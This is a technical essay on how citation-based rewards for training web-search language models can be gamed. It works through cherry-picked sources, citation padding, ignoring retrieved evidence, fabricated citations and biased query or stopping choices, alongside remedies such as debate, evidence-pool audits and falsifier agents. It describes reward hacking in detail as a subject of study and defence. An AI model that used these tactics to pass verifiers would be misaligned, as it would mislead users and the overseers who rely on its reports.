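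Making the verifier in the opening example stricter shows the benefit of that preference. Suppose it rejects 30% of true claims of kind A and half of those of kind B, while false acceptance falls to 2% for kind A and 30% for kind B. Kind A now earns an average reward of 0.496 and kind B earns 0.34, so training again favors the kind that is more often true, even though the verifier rejects many more true claims than before. The true claims it rejects are mainly those that few pages confirm, so the policy gets little reward for making them.

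## Citing only the favourable sources

When the policy chooses which sources to cite, a verifier that reads only those sources can correctly judge that they support every claim and still reward a false answer. Pages that the policy opened but didn't cite don't affect the score, even if they contradict the answer.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described this problem in *WebGPT* (2021). They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links and quote passages, and the model wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted. Human labelers compared pairs of answers together with their quotes, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred those answers to ones written by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

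Nakano and colleagues had good reasons to judge answers by their references. It can take an expert to check a technical claim, but most people can check whether a short passage supports it. Clear instructions are also easier to write for the second task, so labelers agree more often, and users can follow the sources themselves. But the researchers warned that this method rewards models for picking the references most likely to convince labelers, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

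The WebGPT paper reports early signs of cherry-picking in the model's habit of accepting the assumptions built into a question. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. This is only weak evidence of cherry-picking, because a search on a loaded question may return mostly pages that share its assumption.

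### How much three chosen pages prove

Suppose 5% of the pages on one subject support a false claim, and 90% of the pages on another subject support a true one. The policy cites three pages for each claim, and the verifier passes a claim if all three support it.

If the policy picks its pages at random, the true claim passes with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the false one with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. Three supporting pages therefore favor truth by

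$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.05}\right)^3 = 18^3 = 5{,}832 \text{ to } 1$$

Now suppose that the policy first reads $n$ pages and then cites any three that support the claim. If each page supports the claim with probability $s$, the policy finds at least three with probability

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{n}{k} s^k (1-s)^{n-k}$$

| Pages the policy can read | False claim passes | True claim passes | Odds that three supporting citations give in favor of truth |
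|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0125% | 72.9% | 5,832 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.2% | over 99.9% | 87 to 1 |
| 20 | 7.5% | over 99.9% | 13 to 1 |
| 50 | 46% | over 99.9% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% | 1.13 to 1 |

A verifier that starts by assigning a claim a 50% probability of being true should raise that to 99.98% after seeing three randomly chosen pages that all support it. If the policy chose the three pages from a hundred, the verifier should raise it only to 53%, even though the citations look exactly the same.

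The calculation assumes that the pages are independent, that the policy can recognize which ones support the claim, and that the verifier gets no information about the rest. Pages that copy one another break the first assumption. The result also depends on how common the false claim is. If only 1% of pages support it, a policy that reads a hundred pages has an 8% chance of finding three that do, and the odds in favor of truth rise to about 13 to 1. Cherry-picking is therefore most useful for errors that a noticeable minority of pages repeat, such as popular myths and disputed health claims.

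A policy can learn to cite only favourable sources without planning to. Suppose the verifier accepts a single supporting page, and each of eight rollouts states the same false claim and cites one page at random. If about 5% of the pages support the claim, there is a 34% chance that at least one rollout cites a supporting page. That rollout gets the highest advantage, so over many prompts, training can teach the policy to look for pages that support its claims.

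Requiring more citations helps if the pages are independent. With a hundred pages to read, the policy has only a 2.8% chance of finding ten that support the false claim, so ten supporting citations favor truth by about 35 to 1. But many true claims about obscure subjects don't have ten supporting pages, and the policy would lose reward for stating them.

### When omission should count as bad news

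Economists have studied a similar problem in which a seller knows the quality of a product and chooses what to reveal. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analyzed sellers who can withhold information but can't misreport it. A skeptical buyer who knows that the seller has the information treats silence as bad news, so the seller with the best product reveals its quality. A silent seller's product now seems to be second-best or worse, so the seller with the second-best product gains by revealing its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each lower-quality product in turn, until the buyer can infer that a silent seller has the worst product.

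The same reasoning could apply to citations. Suppose a verifier can take into account that the policy read a hundred pages and was free to cite every page that supported its claim. A true claim in the example above would have about 90 supporting pages, so if the policy cites only three, the verifier should rate the claim as probably false.

This inference fails if the verifier lacks information about what the policy could have shown. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news, as long as investors are unsure whether the manager has any. Similarly, a verifier that receives only the final answer can't distinguish a policy that left out contrary evidence from one that found none. The developer can partly fix this by having the training system log every page the policy opens and give the log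 to the verifier. The log doesn't help if the policy learns to avoid opening contrary pages.

A limit on the number of citations can also make the inference useless. If the policy may cite only three pages, it has to leave out most of its supporting pages even when the claim is true, so the omissions provide little information.

The verifier also has to be sceptical, and people often aren't sceptical enough. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was, and senders took advantage by withholding unfavourable results. A language-model verifier may be no more sceptical, particularly if it is prompted only to check whether the cited passages support each claim.

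### The citation reward in DR Tulu

Some recent rewards score citations automatically. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward in training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and then write long reports. Each citation points to a stored snippet of a page that the search tools returned.

1. A language model extracts the claims from the report, along with the snippets cited for each.
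2. A program computes $R_{\text{fmt}}$, the share of cited snippet labels that actually exist in the store. A report without citations gets 0.
3. For each cited claim, a judge decides whether the snippets together support it fully ($r = 1$), partially ($r = 0.5$) or not at all ($r = 0$). It also decides whether they are relevant ($p = 1$) or irrelevant ($p = 0$).
4. For a claim without a citation, $p$ is 1, while $r$ is 0 if the claim needed a citation and 1 if it didn't.
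5. The claim's score is $f = 2rp/(r+p)$, or 0 if both are 0. The reward combines the average claim score $\bar f$ with the share of valid labels:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

No term in the reward penalizes omitting contrary evidence. Suppose the policy finds two trials in which a drug relieved migraines and five in which it had no effect, and writes "Trials show that the drug relieves migraines". All the cited labels in the table below are valid.

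| What the policy writes and cites | Average claim score | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, with the two favorable trials | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same claim, with all seven trials, so that the judge finds partial support | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The claim with the favorable trials, and a well-supported sentence about the other five | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same two sentences, but the judge finds the second only partially supported | 0.83 | 0.90 |

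In this example, mentioning the contrary trials never raises the reward and sometimes lowers it. If other claims in the report had scored badly, a well-supported sentence about the five trials would raise the average, but a well-supported sentence about anything else would raise it just as much. The policy also gets a separate reward for up to three searches, which encourages it to look for more evidence but doesn't require it to report what it finds.

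The citation reward was only a small part of the training. Shao and colleagues switched it off after the first 650 steps of the main run, and training with and without it gave similar performance. Most of the training signal came from rubrics that another language model writes for each question. That model receives search results before training starts, and several rollouts with their search records during training. If one rollout reports the five failed trials, the model can add a criterion that rewards mentioning them, which gives the policy some incentive to report contrary evidence.

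But the process can miss omissions in two ways. The prompt for new criteria steers negative ones toward active mistakes and away from missing features. The system also deletes any criterion added during training on which all the rollouts get the same score. If every rollout leaves out the failed trials, they all score 0 on a criterion that requires those trials, and the system deletes it when it is most needed. The system keeps the criteria written before training, so a check on omissions would survive if the initial search found the trials and the model wrote a criterion about them.

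Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the harms that such systems may amplify. They used questions about genetic diseases to measure how often the cited sources supported the model's claims, but a report that cites only favourable sources can also score well on this measure.

### The CaRR reward and a known answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also scores citations, using a reward called CaRR, but on questions with known short answers. Each question takes several steps to answer, as in finding a film whose director was born in the same town as the founder of a certain company. Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements with placeholders for the unnamed people, places and things. The reward then checks three conditions for each statement.

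1. The final response must name everything that the statement leaves unnamed. In the example, "the director was born in the town" needs both the director and the town.
2. The pages that the policy cites must fully support the completed statement. The judge reads the text that the policy retrieved from those pages, for up to 20 addresses. The limit prevents the policy from raising its score by citing a huge number of pages.
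3. The statement must connect to the final answer through other supported statements. This stops the policy from collecting credit for a director and a town that have nothing to do with the film it named.

The citation score is the share of statements that pass all three checks. The final reward for rollout $i$ is

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat{R}_r$$

where $R_o$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{R}_r$ is the citation score divided by the highest one in the group. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a correct answer with 6 of 10 statements supported gets $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.925$ if the best rollout supported 8. A wrong answer gets 0 even if its citations support every statement.

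CaRR doesn't penalize omission directly either, and the judge doesn't read the uncited pages, even though they are in the rollout's record. CaRR checks the final answer independently, which makes cherry-picking for a false answer useless. The team's tests with a 4-billion-parameter model show how important this check is. All figures are percent accuracy on benchmarks that require long searches.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
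|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Reward for the answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| CaRR, for correct answers only | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| CaRR without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| CaRR for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

When wrong answers could also earn the citation reward, the model did worse on all four benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lv and colleagues explain that wrong answers then often got positive advantages, especially early in training, when few rollouts in a group were correct. The result shows that rewarding well-cited wrong answers can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't show that the policy hid contrary pages.

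The reward depends on questions with a single known answer and several explicit conditions. The researchers acknowledge that it may not transfer directly to training on open-ended questions. For the migraine drug, there may be no answer key for distinguishing a selective report from a fair one.

### Padded, unused and invented citations

A policy can also raise a citation reward by citing everything it retrieved. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call this "citation hacking". A judge in their system scores coverage, meaning how much of the evidence needed for the answer appears in the cited documents, and also assigns a redundancy penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations. The training advantage is

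$$A = 2\,\text{Wh}(R) + 3\,\text{Wh}(R_{\text{cov}}) - \text{Wh}(R_{\text{red}})$$

where $R$ is the reward for the answer, and Wh means that the system rescales each score by its average and standard deviation within the group. Coverage has three times the weight of redundancy. If a rollout cites everything and thereby raises its coverage by one standard deviation and its redundancy by two, it still gains $3 - 2 = 1$. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to pad only when the extra citations add little coverage.

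A judge might also treat a contrary source as irrelevant because the correct answer doesn't depend on it. If so, a penalty meant to stop padding would discourage the policy from citing contrary evidence.

The policy can also fail by retrieving pages and then ignoring them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking, and defines it as getting a high reward for correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers while the policy's reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. One sign is that replacing the retrieved text with something quite different doesn't change the answer. Another is that the policy starts to use the same tool for almost everything, although it could also do that because one tool is the best.

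The Proof-of-Use training method makes the policy state after each search whether the results were helpful and which ones it used. The policy gets +1 for a valid and consistent statement and −1 otherwise. A second reward tests whether the statement depends on the evidence. If the policy said "yes", the results were helpful, the system replaces the cited text with unrelated text and measures the probability of "yes" again. The reward is $q - q'$, where $q$ is the original probability and $q'$ is the new one, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives 0.6. If the policy said "no", the system inserts a relevant-looking snippet written by a language model, and the reward is $q' - q$.

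A third reward scores the final answer, at first mainly for agreement with the cited evidence and then, gradually, mainly for correctness as the policy answers more questions correctly. The trained model answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions and 78.0% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, as judged by a language model. A rival system with the same tools, but rewards only for format and correctness, scored 61.7% and 67.4%. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on examples from GPT-5, so the difference may not come entirely from the rewards.

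These rewards make the policy more likely to use the evidence it cites, but no more likely to choose that evidence fairly. A policy that bases its answer on only three favourable pages passes every check. The inserted snippet may be false, so the second reward can teach the policy to trust text because it looks relevant. Emphasising agreement with cited evidence early in training also means that selective citation can earn the most reward when the policy is most often wrong.

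Models can also invent citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The versions ranged from base models, trained only to predict text, to models further trained on instructions and preferences. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one citation that was fabricated or didn't support the claim.

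| | No request for citations | Request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with later training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Some of the increase in the second row is probably due to the models citing more, since one bad citation is enough to count the whole answer. The figures for base models are low partly because those models rarely cited anything. Asking for a long answer without citations produced fewer fabrications than asking for citations, by 28.4 percentage points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the registered one, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

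The study doesn't establish that rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that later training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure sources, where the incentive to invent something would be strongest, but the data didn't confirm this. Models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to give citations they don't have. Naboulsi concludes that settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

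Invented citations are the easiest of these problems to catch when the policy can cite only stored pages, because a program can look up each label, as DR Tulu's does. Citations written from memory are much harder to check. In Naboulsi's study, automatic searches of five databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, and a language model with web access had to recheck the doubtful cases.

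### What a verifier can notice

Some fact-checking systems have a verdict for mixed evidence, such as "inconclusive" in the work of Chen, Asai and colleagues. *AVeriTeC* (2023), by Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, is a collection of real claims with a combined label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which also covers claims that are technically true but misleading. A verifier can use such a verdict properly only if it has evidence from both sides. If it has only three pages chosen to support a claim, even a perfect verifier would find no conflict in them and no reason to call the evidence inconclusive.

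The verifier might still discount a claim if the sources were weak or the claim contradicted what it had learned in training. But it might also reward features that don't indicate reliability. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The preference model favored the models with later training 86% of the time, even though they fabricated far more, mainly because they gave more citations. The result shows that counting citations can favor the less reliable model, but not how often a capable verifier would make the same mistake, because this grader was deliberately naive.

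Verifiers make few mistakes when judging only whether a page supports a statement. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues checked their judge by hand, it was right on 95.1% of 164 statements, although these came from only ten rollouts. A judge that accurate would still pass the migraine claim if it was given only the two favourable trials and the claim was worded to match them.

### Scoring against the complete evidence

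One remedy is to compare the policy's citations with a complete list of the relevant sources. If $C$ is the set of pages that the policy cites and $G$ is the complete set, a simple overlap score is

$$F = \frac{2\,|C \cap G|}{|C| + |G|}$$

Suppose $G$ contains four pages that support a claim and six that contradict it. A policy that cites three of the supporting pages gets $6/13 = 0.46$. Citing all ten pages gets 1, and citing all ten plus ten irrelevant pages gets $20/30 = 0.67$. The score therefore drops both when a policy omits pages in $G$ and when it adds irrelevant ones.

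This works only if the complete set includes the contrary pages. Many question sets list only the facts needed to reach the correct answer. If $G$ contains three supporting pages, citing exactly those earns a perfect score, and adding a page that contradicts them lowers it to $6/7 = 0.86$. The coverage score of Zhang, Fan and colleagues has this limitation, because their judge compares citations with a list of the facts needed for the known answer. That is reasonable for questions with one clear answer but not for disputed ones.

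Somebody also has to find the complete set. A developer can do this for a small stored collection, but can never be sure that a search of the live web found everything. An easier substitute is to pool the pages that different rollouts find, much as DR Tulu's rubric writer sees several search records. If each of eight rollouts independently has a 30% chance of opening an important contrary page, there is a 94% chance that at least one does. The verifier could then use that page when scoring all eight.

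The pool gets worse if training makes the policy less likely to open contrary pages. If each rollout has only a 5% chance of opening the contrary page, the chance that at least one of the eight opens it falls to 34%. A penalty for omitting pages that the policy has opened could itself cause this, since the policy can avoid the penalty by not opening contrary pages.

### Paying an opponent to find contrary sources

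Nakano and colleagues suggested a remedy called debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed training two models to argue opposite sides before a judge. For a web-checked reward, an opposing model would search for pages that contradict the policy's answer and be rewarded when those pages change the verdict.

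Disclosure theory gives some reason to expect this to work. Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between parties with opposed interests can reveal the relevant facts even if the judge isn't sophisticated. The judge no longer has to guess what one side left out, because the other side has a reason to show it.

Experiments with quotations support the idea that one-sided evidence can mislead people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked people to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. In one version, two experts who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. In the other, a single expert, much like a policy that cites only favorable sources, argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. People answered correctly 84% of the time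 with two experts and 74% with one.

Language models have also taken the experts' place. Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of language-model judges from 48% to 76%. But both studies used a single story that contained the answer and that both sides could quote. A web search has no such fixed text, and some of its pages are wrong.

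Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that 90% of pages agree with the truth and 5% agree with the false alternative, and that each side reads a hundred pages and must cite three that support it. The side arguing for the truth almost always finds three, but the other side also does 88% of the time. The judge then sees three pages for each side and can't tell from the count which is right. If each side must cite ten pages, the wrong side finds enough only 2.8% of the time. A debate therefore needs either to let each side cite enough pages to reveal which has more support, or to let each side explain why the other's sources are unreliable.

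A reward that treated any contrary page as a refutation would make things worse, because the opponent could find a few pages against almost any well-known truth. The judge has to weigh the sources, and the opponent can also exploit errors in that weighing.

Training with a critic is at least practical. Shao and colleagues describe a related system called RLAC, which trains a critic to pick out a fact in the answer that is likely to be wrong, so the verifier can concentrate on it. An opponent that runs its own searches can also find a contrary page that none of the policy's rollouts opened, but every debate then requires a second set of searches.

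## Steering the search that gathers the evidence

An evidence set can be one-sided even if the policy cites every page it opened, or if the verifier does all the searching. A search covers only a small part of the evidence pool, and which part depends on how the claim is worded, what the query is, which results are opened, and when the search stops. A policy with a search tool controls all four. Without one, it still words the claim, and it largely controls the query too, because many verifiers search with the text of the claim.

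### The wording of the claim

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes how shortening a claim can change the verdict. For example, a sentence might say that John Smith argued for government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and an extraction model might reduce it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then return pages in which Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the verifier rejects the claim even though the original sentence was true.

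Shortening a claim can also let unrelated evidence support it. In another of their examples, a sentence describing Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies becomes "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect named John Miller supports the shorter version.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test for whether a claim is missing context that would change its verdict. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, the system retrieves evidence for each version separately, and the developer checks whether the verdicts differ. The test was meant for comparing extraction methods, but it could also show whether a policy in training is drifting toward vague claims. That drift is plausible, because each detail a policy leaves out tends to increase the number of pages that could support the claim.

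Rewording can also change how well a fact-checker performs. *Self-Adaptive Paraphrasing and Preference Learning for Improved Claim Verifiability* (2024) trained a model to rephrase claims from tweets to suit a particular fact-checking model. The fact-checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.34 on the unchanged tweets to 0.40 after the first round of paraphrasing and 0.43 in later rounds. A model prompted without any examples or special training did about as well, so the training added little. The paraphrasing was meant to make verdicts more accurate, but a policy rewarded for passing the check could learn wordings that make false claims pass.

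### The claim as the query

Chen and colleagues' binary reward uses the prompt and the policy's answer together as the search query, and its keyword search gives rare words more weight. If the answer names the wrong person, a passage containing that name will usually rank above a similar passage with the right name.

Long answers create another problem, because the reward uses only eight passages. If an answer has twenty sentences and each passage covers one of them, at least twelve sentences go unchecked, and errors in them don't lower the reward. Coverage is probably better in practice, because one passage often covers several sentences.

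A search can also miss the page that refutes a false claim if the two share few words. *SUCEA* (2025) deals with claims written to fool retrieval systems in this way. The system splits each claim into parts, runs a first search, uses the results to rephrase the parts, and searches again. A verifier could do the same with a policy's claims, but each claim would need a second search.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much the search text matters in a fact-checking system called HerO. In HerO, a language model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, and the system retrieves stored documents that resemble it. For each of 500 claims, they had the model write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one presenting both sides.

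The paper compared the retrieved documents using Jaccard similarity, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. The paper summarizes this as about half of the documents being unique to each perspective. But if the sets were the same size, a similarity of 0.42 means that each shared 59% of its documents with the other, so the difference is somewhat smaller than the summary suggests.

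The final verdicts hardly changed, possibly because the stored documents mostly agreed about each claim, so a different selection still supported the same verdict. A one-sided search can distort verdicts more when the documents disagree. The model also sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it treated as false, which biased the search toward documents that refute the claim.

The evidence from commercial search engines is weaker. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) rated the sources of more than 5,000 results for factual reliability. Left-leaning queries returned less reliable sources than neutral queries did. The paper concludes the same about right-leaning queries, but that difference was not statistically significant in its main test.

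Wording also affects how a model interprets evidence it already has. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers when the question changed but the facts stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), health questions that presupposed a wrong answer produced fewer correct responses than neutral questions, often even when the model had helpful documents. A verifier might therefore judge two wordings of a claim differently even if both searches return the same pages.

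### How a wrong suggestion affects a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, traced the effect of a wrong suggestion from the query to the final answer. They created collections of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so models couldn't answer from memory. In the experiment on confirmation bias, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. The user either just asked the question or also said they believed the wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The model could make up to eight calls to search or open a document.

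The table shows how much the wrong suggestion lowered three rates, in percentage points. "Contrary" documents are those that support the right answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches returned a contrary document | Model opened a contrary document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
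| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

The two GPT models' errors came mostly from their search queries. The share of Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and the keyword search then returned mostly documents supporting that name. Qwen3-Next still usually found contrary documents but opened them much less often. The other three models opened them nearly as often as before but still gave more wrong answers.

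Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for confirmation or merely included the name in its query. The distinction may not matter much for a web-checked reward, because a verifier that searches with the text of a claim always includes the claimed name. It may therefore get the same one-sided results even if it isn't looking for confirmation.

### Which results to open

Changing the order of the results can also change the answer. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results at three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. They then swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. The model had only three calls in total, so it could open at most two documents after a search.

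Putting the wrong document first made models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The comparison isn't exact, because the full-evidence version also removed the limit on calls and included documents from beyond the first page.

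When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document. Giving a verifier more pages would therefore help some models much more than others.

### When to stop

A search can be biased even if it opens pages at random and counts every page it opens. Suppose half the pages in a large pool support a claim. An agent opens one page at a time and stops as soon as supporting pages outnumber opposing ones, or after nine pages. It ends with more supporting than opposing pages 75% of the time. If it always read nine pages, this would happen 50% of the time.

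The agent stops searching when early evidence favors the claim but keeps searching when it goes against the claim, so the stopping rule affects what evidence the agent gathers. A reward for supported claims could encourage this rule, since further reading can't improve a score that is already at its maximum.

Agents can also fail to abandon an unproductive search. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier steps that had led nowhere, then checked whether the models switched to the line of search that led to the answer. Without a record, Qwen3-Next switched in every trial. It switched in 87% of trials with an equally long record of neutral work, and in 23.5% with the record of failed work. In seven other models, the failed work lowered switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with neutral work. An agent that keeps following the wrong lead may run out of searches before it finds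 contrary evidence.

### Comparing the opened documents with the pool

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (September 2026), by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, describes a way to audit these choices together. They are a different team from Xiao and Yu. The audit gives each document an evidence score from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it), then compares the average score of the documents an agent opened with the average for the whole pool. The pool average doesn't measure truth, because most of the pool may be wrong.

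An auditor usually wants to estimate the pool average without scoring every document. The team's method, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts with a model that predicts each document's score before the search begins. It then uses the opened documents to correct the average prediction:

$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average prediction for all $N$ documents, $K$ is the maximum number of rounds and $T$ is the number that took place. In round $t$, the agent opens a document with predicted score $m_t$ and actual score $Y_t$. The system logs the probability $p_t$ of choosing that document and the probability $s_t$ of the search lasting until that round. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents that the search was unlikely to reach, since they represent others that it missed.

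Suppose there are six studies of whether a supplement improves sleep. Two find that it does (+1 each) and four find that it makes sleep worse (−1 each), so the pool average is −0.33. The query "supplement improves sleep" ranks the favorable studies first. In each of two rounds, the agent has a 40% chance of opening each favorable study and a 5% chance of opening each unfavorable one. It can open the same study twice, and it never stops early, so $s_t = 1$.

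Suppose the model predicts +0.5 for each favorable study and −0.5 for each unfavorable one, so its average prediction is −0.17. Opening a favorable study then adds $(1-0.5)/(6 \times 0.4) = 0.21$ to the sum, and opening an unfavorable one adds $(-1+0.5)/(6 \times 0.05) = -1.67$. The last column uses only half of this correction.

| Studies opened | Probability | Average of opened studies | Full correction | Half correction |
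|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two favorable | 64% | +1.00 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.53 |
| Two unfavorable | 4% | −1.00 | −1.83 | −1.00 |
| Average over many searches | | +0.60 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

The full correction is right on average, but its estimates vary widely, and one falls outside the possible range of −1 to +1. CESS therefore keeps only part of the correction and limits the result to that range. In this example, keeping half the correction gives an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.48 for the full correction and 0.99 for the opened studies. The prediction alone has an even smaller error, 0.17, which shows how much the method's accuracy can depend on a good predictor.

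### What the audit found

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two language models searched for four rounds with the documents in three different orders: the original ranking, supporting studies first, and opposing studies first. Xiao, Wang and colleagues also tested the public agent Open Deep Research on 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM collection. They analyzed the first two documents the agent selected in each of 216 searches.

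"Error" is the average distance from the pool average. "Order" is how much the estimate changes between supporting-first and opposing-first rankings.

| Estimate | MS2 error | MS2 order | Public agent error | Public agent order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
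| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the average of the opened documents, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and sensitivity to order by 39.4% on MS2. On the public agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%. But the prediction alone reduced the public agent's error by 58%, so the logged probabilities contributed little to the error reduction.

In one longer test on PERSPECTRUM, with up to ten rounds, a simpler method had a lower error than CESS (0.243 compared with 0.310). It moved the average of the opened documents three-quarters of the way toward a typical value from other questions. CESS was less sensitive to order, at 0.161 compared with 0.239. Across 28 comparisons at equal error, CESS was clearly less sensitive to order in ten, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. The evidence that the opened documents misrepresent the pool is therefore stronger than the evidence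 that CESS is the best way to correct for it.

Each pair of the public agent's searches started with the same query but ranked the documents differently. By the fourth round, the agent's queries differed in 63.9% of pairs, so a one-sided first page of results can lead to more one-sided queries later.

CESS needs a fixed list of documents, some chance of opening each one, and a log of those probabilities. A verifier with a stored collection could meet these conditions if the developer added some randomness to its search. A live search engine doesn't provide these probabilities, and many pages have no realistic chance of appearing in its results.

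If a known share of the pool is unreachable, the method can give a range instead. For example, if 30% of documents are unreachable and the rest average +0.2, the pool average lies between −0.16 and +0.44. In a simulation in which only 3.6% of documents were reachable, the ranges always contained the right value, but they would have covered about 96% of the scale.

### Why the correction hides the effect of the search

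Xiao, Wang and colleagues also prove that an estimate designed to recover the pool average under any search can't show how one search differs from another. Suppose the sleep search now ranks unfavorable studies first, so that 90% of the studies it opens are unfavorable. The average of the opened studies falls by 1.40, from +0.60 to −0.80, but the full correction averages −0.33 under both rankings. Comparing the corrected estimates would therefore suggest that the change in ranking had no effect.

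Measuring the effect of a search requires changing part of it and comparing the documents the agent opens. The team did this in 4,800 runs on MS2 questions, varying whether the agent chose the documents or they were picked at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search always ran for ten rounds. Differences between the corrected estimates were only weakly related to the measured effect of the agent's choices (rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27).

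When the team repeated a question, the effect of choosing documents was fairly consistent, with a repeatability of about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect of stopping had a repeatability of only about 0.10. Biased stopping is easy to demonstrate in theory, but these runs don't show that it affects particular questions in a consistent direction.

### Searching for counter-evidence

A simple remedy is to instruct the agent to look for evidence against its leading answer. When Xiao and Yu did this after a wrong suggestion, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Luna and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 also improved by 30 points, although it opened contrary documents only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A reward that only counted the contrary documents an agent opened could therefore fail to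 reward improvements and could reward changes that lower accuracy.

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the task to a separate agent. A Searcher gathers evidence and proposes candidate answers. At regular checkpoints, Falsifiers search independently for evidence against each candidate and label that candidate "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". They also list the conditions it fails and suggest further searches. Unlike the debating models in the previous section, a Falsifier doesn't argue for a rival answer.

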